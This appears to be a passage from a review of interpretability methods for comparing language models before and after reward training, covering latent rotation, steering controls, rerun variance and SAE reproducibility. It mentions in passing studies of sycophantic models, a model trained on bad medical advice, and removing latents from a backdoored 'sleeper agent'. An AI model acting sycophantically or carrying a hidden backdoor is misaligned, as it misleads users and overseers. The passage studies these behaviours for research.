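### A direction that rotated

Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical latent for confessing previous faults that appears in a fine-tuned model but not in the original. This difference doesn't establish that the fine-tuned model uses the latent, or that the original lacks a representation that could steer it towards confessing. They add that fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing concept, and that dictionary methods, even with BatchTopK, can't yet distinguish a rotated concept from a new one. They therefore recommend treating every latent that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis.

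Latent Scaling can mistake an old concept for a new one if the concept's direction rotates during training. If the concept keeps its strength but rotates by an angle $\theta$, and nothing else overlaps with it, the scaling ratio is $\cos\theta$. A rotation of 60° gives 0.5, which correctly indicates that the concept was partly present. A rotation of 80° gives 0.17, below the cut-off of 0.2, so the old concept would be classified as new. Such large rotations are probably rarer after RLVR than after SFT because RLVR's weight updates are small, but the researcher still has to check for them.

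One way to check is to look for the concept in the starting checkpoint without assuming its direction. The researcher collects tokens where the latent fires and similar tokens where it doesn't, runs the starting checkpoint on both sets, and subtracts the averages:

$$v=\mathbb{E}\left[h^{\text{before}}\mid z>0\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[h^{\text{before}}\mid z=0\right]$$

If $v$ separates new examples of the two kinds, the starting checkpoint already contains the information. If steering the starting checkpoint with $v$ also produces the behaviour, a rotated or repurposed concept is a better explanation than a new one. Separation alone isn't enough to support this explanation, because a model can represent information that it never uses. The two sets of tokens must match in topic and format, or $v$ will capture those differences instead.

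A latent that first appears after reward training can still be part of a computation the model performed before training. Barez and colleagues cite research on pretraining in which the components implementing an algorithm changed while the algorithm stayed the same.

### Text cues and overstated labels

Researchers usually name a latent after the text that activates it most strongly, but the latent may detect something much simpler than the name suggests. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested this on latents that seemed to represent reasoning. For each model and layer, it took the top 100 candidates and inserted the tokens that activated them most into text without reasoning. Most of the latents became substantially more active. The average increase was about 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations, and only a minority of latents depended on the wider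 context.

Such a latent may still be useful for reasoning, since a model could use the word "therefore" as a cue for what should come next. But examples that look like reasoning are not enough to justify calling it a reasoning latent.

Reward training makes this problem worse because it changes which words the model writes. If the model writes "wait" more often after training, a latent for that word will fire more often on its answers, even if the model processes the word exactly as it did before. Running both checkpoints on the same text removes this effect. Inserting the word into unrelated text then tests whether the word alone makes the latent fire.

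A latent's effect on the output may also differ from what the examples that activate it most strongly suggest. In a model that *Delta-Crosscoder* tested for a hidden word, one latent fired on riddles about gold. Steering with it made the model hint and speak in riddles, but didn't make it name the word. In a model trained on bad medical advice, steering often produced risky financial suggestions instead of medical ones. A third model had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences. The latent fired on cats and numbers, but steering the original model with it made that model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

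The name of the behaviour can also be too broad. When Chen and colleagues changed the form of the user's opinion in the sycophancy study, eight of the ten early heads with the largest effects stayed the same. This held for open-ended questions, for opinions given in a second turn, and for opinions that described the wrong answer without using any of its words. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", just four of the ten were the same. Several of the heads specific to this case carried the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. A latent for the user's stated opinion would therefore explain sycophancy towards that opinion but miss the kind that follows "Are you sure?"

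Chen and colleagues also tested what information the opinion heads carry. They copied head outputs from one trivia question to an unrelated one and measured how much more likely the first question's wrong answer became. Copying the outputs of opinion heads had about a fifth of the effect of copying those of answer-selecting heads. The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the answer in the prompt, so "carries the wrong answer" would be an inaccurate label for them.

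### An order for the tests

Before starting, the researcher should set aside some prompts and use the rest to choose the latent and the steering strength.

1. Steer with the candidate and with random latents from the same dictionary. The random latents should fire about as often and as strongly as the candidate and have decoder vectors of similar length. With 20 of them, a candidate with no special effect would still beat them all once in 21 attempts. If the researcher tries three candidates, the chance that at least one does so rises to 3 in 23, so more controls are necessary.

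2. Use moderate steering strengths, within the range that the latent reaches by itself in the reward-trained model, and report the results at every strength. Transformer layers usually rescale the residual stream before they read it, so a very large vector drowns out everything else. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 300 to an activation of length 100 shrinks the original content to 32% of its former size after rescaling. A vector of length 30 leaves 96%.

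3. Remove the latent from the reward-trained model, first by undoing its change and then by setting it to zero. Test an unrelated ability at the same time, because an intervention that damages the whole model will also abolish the behaviour. If the behaviour survives, remove groups of latents with similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues had to do for the sleeper agent.

4. Repeat the tests on the held-out prompts. These should include new wordings and formats, as well as requests where the behaviour would be inappropriate, and the results should cover complete test sets.

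5. Apply the same intervention to the starting checkpoint and to the SFT control. If steering produces the behaviour in the starting checkpoint, its later layers could already respond to the direction, and training may mainly have changed when the direction appears. If steering has no effect there, try the direction $v$ before concluding that the mechanism is new. If the latent changed equally in the SFT control, the reward is not needed to explain it.

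## Measuring how much two runs of the same training differ

A latent can pass every causal test and still have appeared by chance in one training run. The random seed sets the order of the training data and the initial values of any weights that training adds. In reinforcement learning, it also affects which answers the model samples. Training the same starting checkpoint twice with the same recipe but different seeds therefore gives two different models. Each model differs from the starting checkpoint both in ways the recipe reliably produces and in ways specific to that run, and comparing a single pair of checkpoints can't separate the two.

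Two runs of the same training can differ substantially. About 40% of the weights that changed in one DPO run did not change in a second run with another seed. The RL-specific latents described earlier come from single training runs, so nobody knows how many would reappear in a second run.

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, compared the change from training with the variation between reruns. (The sycophancy study discussed earlier is by a different Chen.) They trained Qwen3-1.7B to call functions by three methods:

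- SFT on 900 examples for 29 steps, with four runs and one earlier checkpoint.
- DPO on 398 preference pairs, with four runs of 12 steps and four more that they measured after 29 and 60 steps.
- GRPO for 100 to 300 steps with a reward for correct calls. One of the runs had a modified reward.

SFT and DPO used LoRA and trained 0.37% of the parameters, while GRPO trained all of them. Every run began from the same checkpoint, which the researchers call a base model. However, its first answers to the function-calling prompts were long passages of thinking, which suggests it was the post-trained release of Qwen3-1.7B.

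### A graph of latents that fire together

Chen and colleagues used one fixed SAE at layer 14 and another at layer 22, both trained on the original model. Each has 32,768 latents, of which 50 fire at a time. They ran every checkpoint on 500 short extracts of general text and recorded the latents' strengths at the last token. For latent $i$ at layer 14 and latent $j$ at layer 22, the weight of the connecting edge is the average product of their strengths:

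$$w_{ij}=\frac{1}{500}\sum_{x} z_i^{(14)}(x)\,z_j^{(22)}(x)$$

Each extract contributes only its 2,000 largest products. The 10,000 edges with the largest weights form the co-activation graph. An edge means that two latents tend to activate strongly on the same text, not that one causes the other.

The displacement between two checkpoints $A$ and $B$ is the share of edges that their graphs don't have in common:

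$$D(A,B)=1-\frac{|E_A\cap E_B|}{|E_A\cup E_B|}$$

where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the two sets of edges. If training replaces 300 of the 10,000 edges, the graphs share 9,700 of 10,300, and the displacement is 0.058.

With $k$ runs of one recipe, there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs of trained models, and the range of displacements between them is the rerun band. A run $M_s$ lies outside the band if it is further from the starting checkpoint $M_0$ than any two reruns are from each other:

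$$D(M_0,M_s)>\max_{t<u}D(M_t,M_u)$$

| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the start | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
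| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

SFT clearly moved the graph further from the starting model than SFT reruns differed from each other, and the same happened on a second model with a different family of SAEs. But the distance between two SFT runs was still more than half the distance from either run to the starting model. A researcher with only one SFT model might attribute all of its change to the training recipe, even though some of it varies between runs.

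The DPO runs are at the edge of their band. Their average displacement hardly grew with training, from 0.0327 at 12 steps to 0.0342 at 60, so small variations determine whether a run falls inside or outside. Chen and colleagues had decided in advance to count DPO as detected only if all four runs were outside, which did not happen at any training length. The training was also very light. In the 12-step runs, the loss fell from 0.693, its value for an unchanged model, to between 0.62 and 0.65. This corresponds to raising the preferred answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 52% to 54%.

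### Why the GRPO result is a non-detection

All five GRPO runs fell inside their band, although the main GRPO model had learned its task. Its accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling questions rose from 53% before training to about 89%. The SFT model reached 64%, a gain that could be due to chance.

GRPO changed the model's activations as well as its behaviour. In a measurement separate from the graphs, the average change in activations per token had a length of 25.5, compared with 41.9 for SFT. The graph and accuracy results are not directly comparable, because the graph came from general text and the accuracy from function-calling prompts. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the graphs on function-calling prompts, the distances between reruns varied about 25 times as much, and even SFT was no longer detectable.

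The GRPO band is also wider than it should be, because it mixes runs of different lengths and includes the run with a modified reward. A real change is therefore more likely to fall inside the band.

The GRPO runs are about as far from each other as from the starting checkpoint, which is also ambiguous. If the runs scattered at random around the checkpoint, with no change in common, simple geometry suggests that they would be about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the checkpoint. The equal distances could therefore mean that the runs share a change roughly as large as their random differences. But rounding could produce the same pattern. Building the graph of an unchanged model on a different type of GPU moved the graph by 0.03 to 0.037, about as far as GRPO did. If rounding noise shifts every graph by this much, including that of the starting checkpoint, we would expect equal distances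 even if training had changed nothing.

To support a claim of no change, the researchers would need an equivalence test. They would have to decide in advance how small a difference counts as negligible, then show that the true difference is smaller. They did not run an equivalence test, and they describe the result as a non-detection.

Their full protocol also covers only one model of 1.7 billion parameters and a narrow task, with mostly low-rank adapters and a few dozen steps for SFT and DPO. Large-scale training can give different results. In the Tulu 3 series, SFT moved the graph by 0.33 and DPO moved it by a further 0.20. Two models trained by RLVR from the DPO checkpoint moved 0.04 and 0.09 from it and were 0.10 apart. These values aren't comparable with those in the table because they come from different SAEs. They do show that DPO doesn't always move the graph as little as it did in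 the light runs. The public series has only one checkpoint each for SFT and DPO, and the two RLVR models used different algorithms, so no stage has a proper rerun band.

### What a few reruns can prove

SFT's displacement was 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between its reruns. This figure isn't a significance level, because the distances between reruns aren't independent, with six of them coming from just four models.

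Chen and colleagues work out what the band can establish. Their null hypothesis is that the starting checkpoint behaves like one more run of the recipe. Call a model the odd one out if it is further from every other model than any of the others are from each other. Two models, A and B, can't both be the odd one out. Given any third model C, A would have to be further from C than B is, and B further from C than A is. At most one of the $k+1$ models can therefore qualify, and under the null hypothesis each is equally likely to be that one. The chance that it is the starting checkpoint is then

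$$p\le\frac{1}{k+1}$$

With four runs, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.2, however large the effect. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 runs, all outside the band. The researchers later made 20 SFT runs, and all 20 were outside the band, which gives a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048. The null hypothesis is a simplification, since every run starts from the same checkpoint, which is not a product of the recipe.

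Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. At 29 steps, the four SFT runs had displacements of 0.0571 to 0.0615 and the four DPO runs 0.0317 to 0.0356, so the ranges don't overlap. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight runs have the largest displacements, and only two separate the recipes completely. If the recipes had the same effect, the chance of complete separation would be at most 2/70. The researchers calculated this after seeing the results. The separation shows that these two recipes differ, but not that preference optimisation changes a model less than imitation does, because the SFT learning rate was ten times higher and the training data also differed.

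Testing latents one at a time can produce many false positives. If each latent in a dictionary of 73,728 has the same 1/35 chance of separating two groups of four runs by luck, about 2,100 would do so. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a few candidates from one set of runs and testing them on new runs.

### Signatures that training did not cause

Several results in the study first looked like effects of training. One was the concentration of edge weight on a few latents. The top 1% of active layer-22 latents received 42.9% of all incoming edge weight in the GRPO model's graph, but they already received 42.7% before training. The concentration is real, since shuffling the weights among the edges of the starting checkpoint's graph gives only about 33%. A study of the GRPO model alone might have attributed it to reinforcement learning.

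The concentration was about the same in the 1.7-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models when measured by the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that doesn't depend on the dictionary's width. It was 0.73 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger. The share going to the top 1% of the whole dictionary rose from 71.1% to 84.0%, but this is because the larger model's dictionary is twice as wide, so 1% of it is 655 latents instead of 328. An early draft compared the 84.0% with 51.1% in a small model, but the 51.1% was the share going to the top 1% of active latents only.

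Differences between GPU types produced another false result. Chen and colleagues first built the starting checkpoint's graph on one type of GPU and most of the trained models' graphs on others. The number of DPO runs outside the band rose from none at 12 steps to two at 29 and four at 60, which looked like an effect that grew with training. When they rebuilt the graphs on one type of GPU, the counts were three, one and three, and they withdrew the claim. Rebuilding a graph on its original type of GPU reproduced it exactly.

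Researchers often take a fall in the number of active latents as a sign that training made a model's representations sparser. This SAE always keeps exactly 50 latents active, so the number could not have changed.

### A changed graph without a changed mechanism

Most of the edges that SFT removed but GRPO kept led to a single latent, which fires on digits, spaces and formatting. The edges that weakened came largely from latents for boilerplate text, but the causal link between these latents and the formatting latent was no weaker after SFT. Removing the boilerplate latents' contributions raised the formatting latent's activation by 4.9% in the starting checkpoint and 5.7% in the SFT model. The weaker edges therefore don't by themselves show that SFT taught the model to pay less attention to boilerplate.

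They then ran a larger test, with its rules set in advance, on 4,816 new prompts. It compared two groups of layer-14 latents, those with edges only in the SFT graph ($S$) and those with edges only in the starting graph ($B$). For each model, they replaced a group's contributions with those from another prompt and measured the KL divergence $\Delta$ between the original and altered outputs. If SFT had given its own group a new role, that group should matter more in the SFT model, relative to the other group, than it did before training:

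$$\left[\Delta_{\text{SFT}}(S)-\Delta_{\text{SFT}}(B)\right]-\left[\Delta_{\text{start}}(S)-\Delta_{\text{start}}(B)\right]>0$$

They repeated the test on graphs of three sizes. With 10,000 edges, disturbing the SFT group changed the SFT model's output 12 times as much as disturbing random latents that fire about as often. The ratio of medians was only 3.5, so a minority of prompts contributed much of the effect. The expression above was −0.016 with 10,000 edges and −0.027 with 5,000. Both values are reliably below zero, the opposite of the prediction, but small beside the group's total effects of 0.37 and 0.55. With 2,000 edges, disturbing the SFT group changed the output less than disturbing random latents, so the test was invalid by its own rules.

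The latents in the SFT group affected the output before training as well as after it. The study therefore shows that training repeatably changes which latents fire together, but it gives no evidence of a new mechanism.

### Noise in the dictionary

Repeating the training run accounts for only one source of chance, because the dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also depends on a random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to those of the same partner. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, while smaller SAEs trained on a 160-million-parameter model shared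 42%.

Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings, so a clear meaning doesn't show that a second SAE would find the same latent. SAEs with a fixed number of active latents were also less repeatable than those trained with the L1 penalty. BatchTopK crosscoders similarly limit the number of active latents, so their latents may also be harder to reproduce, though Paulo and Belrose did not test crosscoders.

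In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, and on average a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Their model and dictionary were smaller, and they compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test. Most latents reappeared in either nearly all of the other SAEs or hardly any. The unstable ones fired less often, usually responded to surface details such as fragments of words, and had little effect on the model's predictions when removed. Together, however, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE. If a latent from a model comparison fails to reappear in a new dictionary, the researcher should therefore check whether several latents in that dictionary together cover its direction.

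In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an SAE's apparent success depends on learning the right directions. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts held at or near random values. These controls scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs.

The strongest of these controls is only partly random, because each decoder direction can move until its cosine similarity to its random starting point falls to 0.8. A direction that moves that far can reach a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, far more than two random directions would have in a space this large. When the decoder directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also cites a causal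 test on a grammatical task that distinguishes trained dictionaries from fixed random ones. The results still show that an interpretable latent, or even a successful edit, is weak evidence that the SAE found a direction the model uses.

Chen and colleagues ran this kind of control on their own result, replacing the trained SAEs with random directions. SFT was still 16.4 standard deviations away from the average distance between GRPO runs, compared with 15.9 for the trained SAEs in the same analysis, so detecting the change didn't require trained SAEs. The control can't confirm what the latents involved mean, because that interpretation depends entirely on the trained SAEs. The researchers tried only one set of random directions.

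### An affordable minimum

Building a graph took less than ten minutes, and Chen and colleagues estimate about 35 GPU-hours for their original set of results, though they don't know whether this includes the GRPO training. For a small model, a researcher could afford the following:

1. Train three models with the reward and three SFT controls from the same starting checkpoint, and state in advance which group should show the larger change. Complete separation in the predicted direction then has a chance of at most 1 in 20. Without a prediction, four runs of each are necessary.
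2. Use reruns of the recipe in question. Full-parameter SFT runs were 0.095 to 0.126 apart, about three times as far as LoRA runs with the same data and number of steps, so a band from cheap LoRA reruns can't stand in for one from full training.
3. Process every checkpoint on one type of GPU with the same software. Then process the starting checkpoint again on another type to see how much of the band could be rounding.
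4. Calculate every statistic for the starting checkpoint too, and report only the change.
5. Train a second dictionary with a different seed, and repeat the measurement with random directions. An SAE for Gemma 2 2B took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one A100 processor.
6. Report the value for every run, and describe a change inside the band as undetected.

Many published models exist as a single checkpoint from a training recipe too expensive to repeat. Researchers can still run the controls in steps 3 to 5 on these models, but any difference they confirm can't yet be attributed to the recipe, only to that checkpoint.
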